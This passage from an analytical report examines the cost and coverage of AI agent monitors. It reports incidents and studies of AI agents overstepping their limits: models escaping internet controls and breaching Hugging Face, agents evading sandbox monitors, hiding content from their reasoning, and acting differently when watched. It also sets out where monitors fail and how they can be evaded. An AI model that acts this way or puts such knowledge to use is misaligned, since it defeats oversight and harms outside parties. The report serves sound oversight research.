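A cascade can also let the cheap stage settle both ends of the scale. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe screens prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. It reads the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, and the decision rule has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

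- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, it treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score is in between, it defers to a language model, which reads the prompt and decides.

The recall formula changes slightly because some attacks no longer need a second flag. If the probe places a share h of attacks above τ₂ and a share m in the middle, and the language model catches a share r₂ of those in the middle, then

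R = h + m · r₂.

Attacks that score below τ₁ are still missed. The language model also can't correct false positives that score above τ₂, so the upper threshold has to be high.

Kramár and colleagues compare systems by a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. Flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are rare. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The best cascade, which sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost.

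Deferring more often than that raised the error again, because the extra deferrals replaced correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones from Flash more often than they corrected the probe's mistakes. The cascade can beat Flash only by leaving some prompts to the probe, since deferring on everything would give it Flash's error rate. The two also make different mistakes. On one set of known attacks the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%, while on attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%.

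The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best deferral point using the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. Both problems are far too small to explain its cost advantage.

If every prompt cost the same to judge, deferring 8% of them to Flash would cost one twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, but the total was one fiftieth. An appendix puts the deferred share at the same setting at about 3%, which would still give one thirty-third. The rest of the gap is probably due to prompt length. The long prompts in the test average over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks have fewer than 10,000, so the total cost depends heavily on which prompts the probe defers. A total of one fiftieth means that a deferred prompt cost about a quarter of the average if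 the share was 8%, or two thirds if it was 3%.

In the cost formula, c₂ should therefore be the average cost of the escalated cases, not of all cases. For agents, this difference could easily make the cascade more expensive, because a long run gives the first stage more chances to flag something and also costs more to read.

### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

The simplest probe for a whole prompt scores each token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they carry one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average, so they barely change it. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but then a single odd token anywhere in a very long prompt can trigger a flag. Kramár and colleagues tested both approaches and several in between. They trained all the probes in this table on short prompts only.

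| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (worst version) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A cascade that escalates only what the averaging probe flags would miss at least 99% of long attacks, no matter how good its second stage was. A cascade built on the probe in the third row would escalate most of the longest and most expensive prompts, which would defeat the purpose of screening. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row. It missed slightly fewer long attacks than Flash, which missed 6.1%. A weighted-average probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but its training was 22 times as expensive.

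Monitors that add up evidence over an agent's run, such as the DART probe, have a similar problem, because harmless steps also move the agent's internal state slightly in the harmful direction. If each harmless step contributes 0.05 on average and one hidden instruction contributes 1, then 50 harmless steps contribute 2.5, which hides the instruction's contribution.

Wang and colleagues correct for this when they choose the direction. They start from w, the difference between the average harmful movement and the average harmless one, and remove whatever part of it lies along the average harmless movement d (scaled to length 1):

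u = w − (w · d) d.

An average harmless step then adds nothing to the total. The correction also removes the main directions in which harmless steps vary, such as the difference between tool outputs and user messages. On a benchmark where about a quarter of the text segments carried any sign of harm, the uncorrected monitor caught between 7% and 40% of attacks, depending on the model. The corrected one caught 60% to 85%, with no more false alarms and no extra cost per step. As a first stage, it would still permanently miss 15% to 40% of those attacks.

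There is less evidence on how Constitutional Classifiers++ handles long inputs. In their offline comparison of probes, Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, well short of the 50,000 tokens in the earlier example of a 50-step agent run.

### Two stages in Claude Code

Both chat systems look for harmful requests by users. The cascade in Claude Code's auto mode looks for harmful actions by the agent. Its single-token first stage has an instruction to block when in doubt, and the second stage rereads the flagged cases and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

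| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real overeager actions, the first stage's recall r₁ is 93.4% and the overall recall R is 83%, so the second stage's recall r₂ is 83/93.4, or about 89%. The second stage clears 95% of the false alarms it receives, but it also clears 11% of the dangerous actions it receives. It therefore accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of misses, though that is only about five of the 52 actions.

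In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The two stages use the same model, so this cascade saves much less money than one that starts with a probe. The first stage still has to read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the cascade can skip only the written rationale. Suppose the monitor's input has grown to 20,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are new since the last check. At the prices in the 50-step example, the first stage costs about 0.29 cents. Rereading the input from the cache and writing a 400-token rationale add 0.4 cents, but only for the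 8.5% of actions that the first stage flags. The average cost is 0.32 cents per action, compared with 0.49 cents for a single stage that always writes a rationale. The cascade therefore cuts the cost by a third and the time spent waiting for rationales by more than nine tenths.

### Actions that skip the monitor

Auto mode further reduces monitoring costs with rules that let file reads and project edits skip the monitor. These rules act as a free stage before the other two, so neither later stage can catch a dangerous action that the rules let through.

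Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were edits that skipped the monitor. Overall, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Among the 160 actions the monitor judged, it missed 70.3% of dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of safe ones.

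The monitor caught 29.7% of the dangerous actions it judged, but the whole system caught only 19.0%, which implies that the free rules passed about 64% of the dangerous actions to the monitor. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the other 36%, because they never reached it. The system did worst in clean-up tasks, where it missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing the underlying files directly.

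Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous tasks and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Skipping project edits is also reasonable when users review the changes, since they can undo most of them with version control. That justification is weaker for an agent that works unattended for hours.

Anthropic has improved the monitor since then, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reported in August that the share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7% in a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. In the study where people approved planted dangerous commands, the monitor's block rate also stayed flat over long sessions, while people blocked about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

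### Escalation during a long run

Even at the low escalation rate seen in chat, a cascade can be expensive for agents, because the second stage may reread a long transcript at each escalation. Suppose a free probe monitors the 50-step agent and escalates 5.5% of the steps, the rate in Anthropic's chat system. If the second stage costs as much per token as the agent and reads the whole transcript so far each time, without a cache, it costs 5.5% of the 505% calculated earlier, or about 28% of the agent's cost. Reading the whole transcript once at the end would cost 20%. The cascade has the advantage of checking during the run, but it saves money only if the second stage is cheaper per token, reads less or can reuse earlier readings. At a tenth of the agent's price per token, the second stage would cost about 3%.

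The amount of second-stage review also depends on whether one flag escalates a single step or the entire run. If flags were independent, a probe that flags 5.5% of steps would flag at least one step in 94% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.945⁵⁰ ≈ 0.94). A company that sent every flagged run to the second stage would review nearly every 50-step run. Auto mode avoids this by escalating one action at a time.

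The first stage also has to flag the right moment. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector with 847 text-matching rules, the kind of cheap filter a company might put first. It flagged 86% of the runs in which a coding agent went beyond its task. But only 23% of those flags came within three steps after the first violation, and more than three quarters came before the agent had done anything wrong. The detector therefore gave a timely first flag in only about 20% of the bad runs (86% × 23%).

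In a cascade, the second stage would correctly clear most of the early flags because nothing harmful had happened yet. The harmful step would reach the second stage only if the first stage flagged the run again later. An r₁ measured on whole runs can therefore badly overstate how much a step-by-step cascade will catch. Kramár and colleagues' results don't help much here, because their probes read only the model's input and they didn't test flagging an answer partway through.

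### When both stages miss the same cases

Two monitors built from similar models, or given the same text, are likely to miss some of the same harmful cases. If each of two stages would catch 90 of 100 harmful cases when it reviewed all of them, the number they catch together depends on how their misses overlap and how the system combines their results.

| Overlap in misses | Caught if both must flag | Caught if one flag is enough |
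|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 10 cases | 90 | 90 |
| Misses are independent | 81 | 99 |
| No case missed by both | 80 | 100 |

The middle column shows an ordinary cascade, where recall is highest when both stages miss the same cases. Cases that the first stage misses are lost anyway, so recall doesn't fall further if the second stage would have missed them too. But the second stage then can't reveal what the first stage misses.

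A company might check its first stage by sending a random 1% of the unescalated cases to the second stage, which would add about $0.20 per 1,000 trajectories in the $3 cascade above. The second stage would flag nine out of ten harmful cases in the sample if its misses were independent of the first stage's, but none if both stages missed the same cases, and the first stage would then seem perfect. Some of the sample should therefore go to people or to a very different kind of monitor, though a random sample will rarely contain any harmful cases.

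Probes are useful because they work from different information than classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and cost less. They chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

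Auto mode's two stages lack this variety because they share a model and an input. Neither reads the tool outputs, so both will miss a danger that shows up only there. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a separate probe that scans tool outputs for hostile instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attempts to hijack three recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode's protections switched off, so the test shows little about how much those protections add.

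## How much agent activity is monitored

Coverage is the share of all agent activity that a monitor checks. It determines how much monitoring adds to a company's total bill, and it limits how much harm the company can detect, because even a perfect monitor can't catch harm in a run it never checks.

### Coverage, cost and detection

Call coverage k, the overhead ratio on monitored work ρ, and the monitor's recall r. Then

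company-wide overhead = k · ρ

detection ≤ k · r.

Company-wide overhead is the cost of monitoring divided by the cost of all the company's agent inference. Detection is the share of all harmful runs that the company catches. The limit on detection, k · r, assumes harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. Actual detection is usually lower because filters and reviewers dismiss some correct flags.

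Coverage by spending is the right measure for overhead, while coverage by number of runs is usually better for detection. Suppose a company monitors only its long coding sessions, which make up 30% of its runs but 60% of its inference spending. With an overhead ratio of 20%, monitoring adds 12% to the company's agent bill. If every run is equally likely to be harmful, a monitor with 90% recall catches at most 27% of harmful runs. If harm is proportional to spending, it catches at most 54%.

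Monitoring more activity can matter more than using a better monitor. Monitor A from the earlier examples costs $1 per 1,000 trajectories and catches 60% of harmful ones, while monitor B costs $20 and catches 90%. If the agents cost $100 per 1,000 trajectories, the overhead ratios are 1% for A and 20% for B. The table shows the most that each arrangement could detect, depending on how much of the harm occurs in the 30% of activity that B monitors.

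| | Company-wide overhead | 30% of harm is there (even spread) | 80% of harm is there | 5% of harm is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on 30% of activity | 6% | 27% | 72% | 4.5% |
| A on everything | 1% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B on 30%, A on the rest | 6.7% | 69% | 84% | 61.5% |

Running B on 30% of activity costs six times as much as running A on all of it, and catches more harm only if that 30% contains over two thirds of the harm. A company that knows where its risks are might be able to choose such a 30%. But also running A on the other 70% adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overhead and protects the company if it has chosen wrong.

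Human review makes wide coverage more expensive than it appears in the table. Both monitors flag 1% of harmless runs, so in a million runs, A would raise about 10,000 false alarms if it checked everything, and B would raise about 3,000 if it checked 30%. At $5 per review, monitoring and review together cost about $51,000 for A and $21,000 for B. A catches 2.2 times as much harm as B at 2.4 times the cost.

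How a company chooses what to monitor also matters. If it picks 30% of runs at random, an agent can't save its harmful actions for unmonitored runs, unless it can tell which ones those are. Random selection is also good at catching behaviour that recurs. If n runs misbehave independently, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − k · r)ⁿ,

which is 96% for B with ten such runs. If the company leaves out a whole type of work instead, the chance of catching anything there is zero, however often it happens.

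### OpenAI's coverage before July 2026

OpenAI has published more than most companies about which of its agents it monitors. In March 2026 it described a monitor for its internal coding agents and said that less than 0.1% of their traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). But SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor failed to catch in open-ended real traffic.

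The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later produced an outside estimate of coverage. Each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks from July 21, with access to internal code, documentation and staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which examined the system as it existed up to July 21. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates, which count activity as "eligible" if OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor.

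| Internal activity | Eligible for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Codex coding agents | 99.2% |
| All agent traffic through one of OpenAI's main interfaces, the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | 75% to 94% |
| Agents on the research inference service | No estimate |
| Reinforcement-learning training runs | None when the exercise began |

The range for the Responses API is wide, and METR reported substantial uncertainty in both directions. METR could not determine the size of the research inference service, so these figures cannot be combined into an estimate of coverage for the whole company. OpenAI also told METR that it had monitored some training attempts between March and June.

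Eligible traffic doesn't always reach the monitor. OpenAI's monitor skipped compaction events, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). METR estimated that this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July, though OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a precise figure. OpenAI staff had found the problem before the three-week exercise and fixed it while the exercise was under way.

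A 10% loss reduces the 99.2% to about 89%, and the monitor's failures on less than 0.2% of requests barely change that. The unmonitored share was therefore about 11% in those months, over 100 times the share OpenAI had reported in March. Both figures could be right for their periods, but the difference shows that a company can badly misjudge its coverage. If the skipped events were no more harmful than the rest, a monitor with 90% recall could have detected at most 80% of the harm in Codex traffic.

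### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20.

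According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning of many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents, but none of those monitors ran on the evaluations in which the incident happened. If these evaluations had made up 1% of OpenAI's agent activity and the company had monitored the rest, its coverage would have been 99% and its monitors would still have missed the incident.

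OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring system it introduced after the models breached Hugging Face would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned during its investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. Testing a monitor on the incident used to improve it has the same flaw as choosing a threshold on the test data. The result doesn't establish how early the monitors in use in July 2026 would have detected the incident, or how well the new ones would detect a different kind.

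Still, an ordinary monitor would probably have flagged something. The agents sometimes described their own actions as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning. OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its check on individual actions, over a set of the runs and found it would have flagged many dangerous actions. The company does not mention specially tuning Auto-review for this test.

Monitoring even a very small share of the runs might have been enough to raise an alarm. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts. Suppose OpenAI had monitored a random 1% of these runs with a monitor that caught half of the misbehaviour. If every run contained misbehaviour, the expected number of flags would be 6.5, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.8% (1 − 0.995¹³⁰⁰). With an overhead ratio of 20%, this would have added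 0.2% to the cost of the evaluations. The true chance would be lower because some agents refused to take part, and the first flag could have come after the breach.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. In the earlier formula for harm prevented, qₖ, the chance that a response stops the harm, was low even when detection worked, and an extra day's warning would not necessarily have raised it.

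OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered them the highest-risk work. It also deliberately ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. It does not blame cost for the gap in coverage. A shortage of computing power or engineers may have forced it to set priorities, but OpenAI offers no evidence of this. Although the incident is strong evidence that gaps in coverage are dangerous, it is very weak evidence that companies leave them to save money.

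Safeguards other than monitoring were also missing, and some may have been cheaper. In a later test on the same type of task, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. A system prompt costs very little, but it can't alert anyone when it fails.

Harm is likely to concentrate in evaluations of dangerous abilities, because they give capable models difficult tasks, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and the tasks can involve attacking computer systems. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work about two months later, as its *Building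 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

Reading the records afterwards was also expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, reading them all once at $8 per million tokens would have cost about $21,000. METR did far more than that, since it also analyzed about 1.2 million file fragments that the agents had used to communicate. Still, a company that saves money by not monitoring may later have to spend much more to find out what happened.

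### The expanded system and its 20% overhead

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new monitoring requirements the company announced in August. They cover all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on August 7 that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI extended the requirements to everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary use by staff. Weaker models and work without tools are not covered.

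The system is a cascade in which probes run on every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers before any human response: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

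OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call had instead let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI said in its August announcement that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who linked this overhead to internal research. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the company-wide overhead could be almost anything below 20%.

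OpenAI's 20% overhead is much higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimated for its chat classifiers, even though both systems begin with probes. Because probes are so cheap, the later stages probably account for most of OpenAI's cost. If an investigation costs twice as much as the run it examines, investigating 2% of runs would add 4% overhead, and investigating 10% would add 20%. In cyber evaluations, where legitimate work looks like an attack, the system might investigate 30% of runs, which would add 60%. Differences in the share of runs investigated could explain why the cost varies so much, but the August announcement doesn't break the figure down by stage.

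The cost of monitoring is easier to judge alongside the cost of an incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, partly to expand its monitoring, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Two weeks is about 4% of a year. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 20% overhead on generating text adds about 5% to the arithmetic of a training run. Monitoring a run for a whole year would therefore use about as much computing as a two-week pause could waste. (The comparison is rough because chips can do other work during a pause.)

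OpenAI has since changed how it stops agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without internet access. A Japanese news report on the announcement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

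A central stop system now connects to every research inference workload, which is more than the August monitoring requirement covered. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The alert and the decision take much longer. If each takes the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 360 more steps before it stops. This process is fast enough for an incident that develops over days, like the one in July, but too slow to prevent a single irreversible action.

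### Why the same spending can buy less over time

A company that keeps its monitoring coverage and spending constant can still lose safety if its agents become harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent's written reasoning has been especially useful evidence because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts.

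In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which AISI published in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes. A model that can reason more without writing can, in principle, also plan more harm without leaving evidence in its written reasoning.

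OpenAI was extending monitoring to all of Astra's tool use while this source of evidence was becoming less reliable. A company that doubles its coverage from 50% to 100% at an overhead ratio of 20% raises its company-wide overhead from 10% to 20%. If the monitor's recall falls from 80% to 40% over the same period, the maximum share of bad actions it can detect stays at 40%, so the extra overhead doesn't make the company safer.

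The real loss for Astra is unknown but probably smaller than that. Solving a mathematics problem silently is different from hiding a plan over hundreds of steps, where the tool calls remain visible. OpenAI's probes also read activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything.

AISI also tested monitors that read a model's actions but not its reasoning, by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, did so in 32%.

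Those rates exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos's runs. If Mythos refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The increase also combines two changes, since a model can score higher by getting better at escaping or at avoiding the monitor. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

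Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in normal use.

AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. This is particularly worrying when only some work is monitored, because a model that recognises unmonitored work could misbehave only there. It would then be wrong to assume that harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, and high recall on monitored work would be falsely reassuring.

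AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core method of oversight, but 凤凰网 reports that the institute sees no sign of the trend toward harder-to-monitor systems reversing on its own.

Companies can regain some monitorability by changing the agent instead of the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of reasoning. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the abilities of a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's misbehaviour is easier to detect. However, the smaller model needs more inference compute in total.

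The overhead ratio would not show this cost. Suppose a large model does a task for $1.00 and its monitor costs 20 cents. A smaller model does the same task for $1.50, and its monitor costs 24 cents because it has more reasoning to read. Switching to the smaller model lowers the overhead ratio from 20% to 16% but raises the total cost from $1.20 to $1.74. A company would have to compare that $1.74 with the $1.00 it would pay for the large model and no monitor to find the full price of the safer arrangement.

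## Whether competition leads companies to cut costly oversight

A company that pays $1.74 for a well-monitored agent may have to compete with one that pays $1.00 for an unmonitored agent. If customers can't tell the two apart, the second company can charge less, which gives the first a reason to drop its monitor.

Monitoring probably costs too little to ruin a company that pays for it. But much of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company, so even a company with no rivals can save money by skipping it.

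### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an equally capable one built without the safety measures. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and says that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Yudkowsky's version, which the wiki entry *Alignment tax* dates to February 2017, was about time. He proposed that a careful project would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50% or two years, whichever was less.

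In a 2019 talk, whose slides appear in *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano separates paying the alignment tax from reducing it, according to markovial and Dakara's summary. Companies and governments pay the tax when they accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers reduce it when they make safe systems cheaper to build or run. For monitoring, a nearly free probe reduces the tax, while a law or an agreement between companies gets companies to pay it.

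Jan Leike, then the head of OpenAI's safety team, divides the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability that results from alignment. Leike measures it as the percentage of extra inference compute that wins the lost ability back.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback.
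- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

Monitoring overhead is closest to a performance tax. The monitored agent is just as capable, but OpenAI estimates that the same work takes 20% more inference compute, which is a 20% tax by Leike's measure. Wrongly blocked actions increase the tax. Building the monitor is a development tax, and OpenAI's two-week training pause was a time-to-deployment tax.

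Leike's measure can overstate the extra compute that a cascade uses. If a system produces four answers instead of one on a tenth of its tasks, Leike counts a tax of 40%, but the extra compute is only 30% because the system would have produced one of those answers anyway.

### Four premises

The argument that competition will lead companies to cut monitoring needs four premises:

1. Monitoring costs a material amount.
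2. A company that pays for it falls behind one that doesn't.
3. Rivals can skip it without anyone noticing or punishing them.
4. Much of the harm that monitoring prevents would fall on people outside the company.

All four are partly true, and each depends on numbers that vary between companies and kinds of harm.

### A 20% overhead as a delay of 26 days

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports. If OpenAI monitored all of that work at a ratio of 20%, monitoring would cost $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 or more for the heaviest users. (OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.)

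Against this, AI is getting cheaper so fast that a 20% difference soon disappears. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for prices to fall enough to cancel an overhead ratio ρ is

days = 365 · ln(1 + ρ) / ln 13.

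For ρ = 20%, this gives 26 days. So in about four weeks, a company that monitors its agents can offer today's capability at today's price for unmonitored agents. The table shows the same calculation for the chat classifiers that add about 1% and for the monitors in the 50-step example.

| Monitor | Overhead ratio | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chat classifiers with a probe | 1% | 1.4 days |
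| Reads each token once | 20% | 26 days |
| Rereads everything, with caching | 68% | 74 days |
| Rereads everything, no caching | 505% | 256 days |

Falling AI costs don't close the price gap between monitored and unmonitored agents, because rivals' costs fall too. If an unmonitored agent costs $1.00 today and 8 cents in a year, a monitored one that costs $1.20 today will cost 9.6 cents in a year. A customer who compares prices on any given day still finds a 20% gap. At this rate of decline, the company that monitors its agents stays a constant 26 days behind its rivals on price.

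The 13-fold figure also applies to a fixed level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases it on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. When AI gets cheaper, companies tend to run stronger models on more work. Before June, OpenAI's research agents had run for less total time than its staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If monitoring remains a constant fraction of the cost of running agents, spending on it grows in step with spending on agents.

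The ratio of monitoring cost to agent cost would fall if a company could keep the same monitor while its agents got more expensive to run. If the monitor instead became 13 times cheaper in a year and the agents cost the same as before, a 20% ratio would drop to 1.5%. Cheap monitors already match expensive ones on ordinary benchmarks, but they catch few evasive attacks, and newer agents are harder to monitor. The company would therefore have to spend some of the saving on better monitors.

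### What paying does to a company's position

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who rent models through an interface can easily switch. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those competitors were more widely adopted, but they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways, so the limits may not have been the reason.

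A 20% monitoring overhead can raise prices by less than 20%, because inference is only part of the price. If a company charges $100 for a service and spends $50 of that on inference, monitoring all of the inference adds $10 to its costs. The company can raise its price by 10%, the increase that worried Leike, or accept $10 less profit.

A small cost difference drives a company out of business only in a market with many sellers of nearly identical products. Frontier AI has a handful of large sellers, and in the past they have been able to move slowly. OpenAI held GPT-4 for months before releasing it in 2023. Competition has become much tougher since then, but it's hard to say how tough. OpenAI and Anthropic list the same prices for their strongest models, which could mean they compete closely or that neither sees much need to undercut the other.

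Safety measures can also make a product better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of answers. Alignment researchers developed the method, and every major AI company adopted it because it made models more useful. Without this training, a language model tends to continue a text instead of following a request. Leike makes the same point about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. People on average preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

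A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that running a safety measure still has a cost, even when the research behind it also improves the product. This argument fits monitoring well because a monitor that reads a finished run doesn't improve the agent's work. Another commenter added that spending on alignment has an opportunity cost whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere.

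A monitor that checks actions in advance is different because it can replace a person. In OpenAI's illustrative count for its coding agent, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of 10,000 actions, or 3.6 times in a 50-action run. If each interruption takes ten seconds of someone who costs $60 an hour, the interruptions cost 60 cents per run. In the 50-step example, the agent costs 25 cents and a sensible monitor costs between 5 and 17 cents, so the customer saves money by paying for the monitor instead of approving actions manually.

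A rival could offer an even cheaper agent with neither approvals nor a monitor. But its customers would eventually notice deleted files, so they have a reason to pay for protection against such accidents. They have much less reason to pay for a monitor that stops the agent from breaking into a stranger's server.

Monitoring its own research agents slows a company's research. With a fixed amount of computing power, a 20% overhead for monitoring leaves 1/1.2, or 83%, for the agents themselves. Leike argues that overhead matters less for automated alignment research, because the results don't compete in a market and the work may be a small part of the total. If alignment work costs 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% overhead raises that to only 11%. Losing a sixth of the agents' work is a more serious handicap for research on making models more capable, though that research probably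 slows by less than a sixth because people and ideas also limit it.

### Whether anyone would notice

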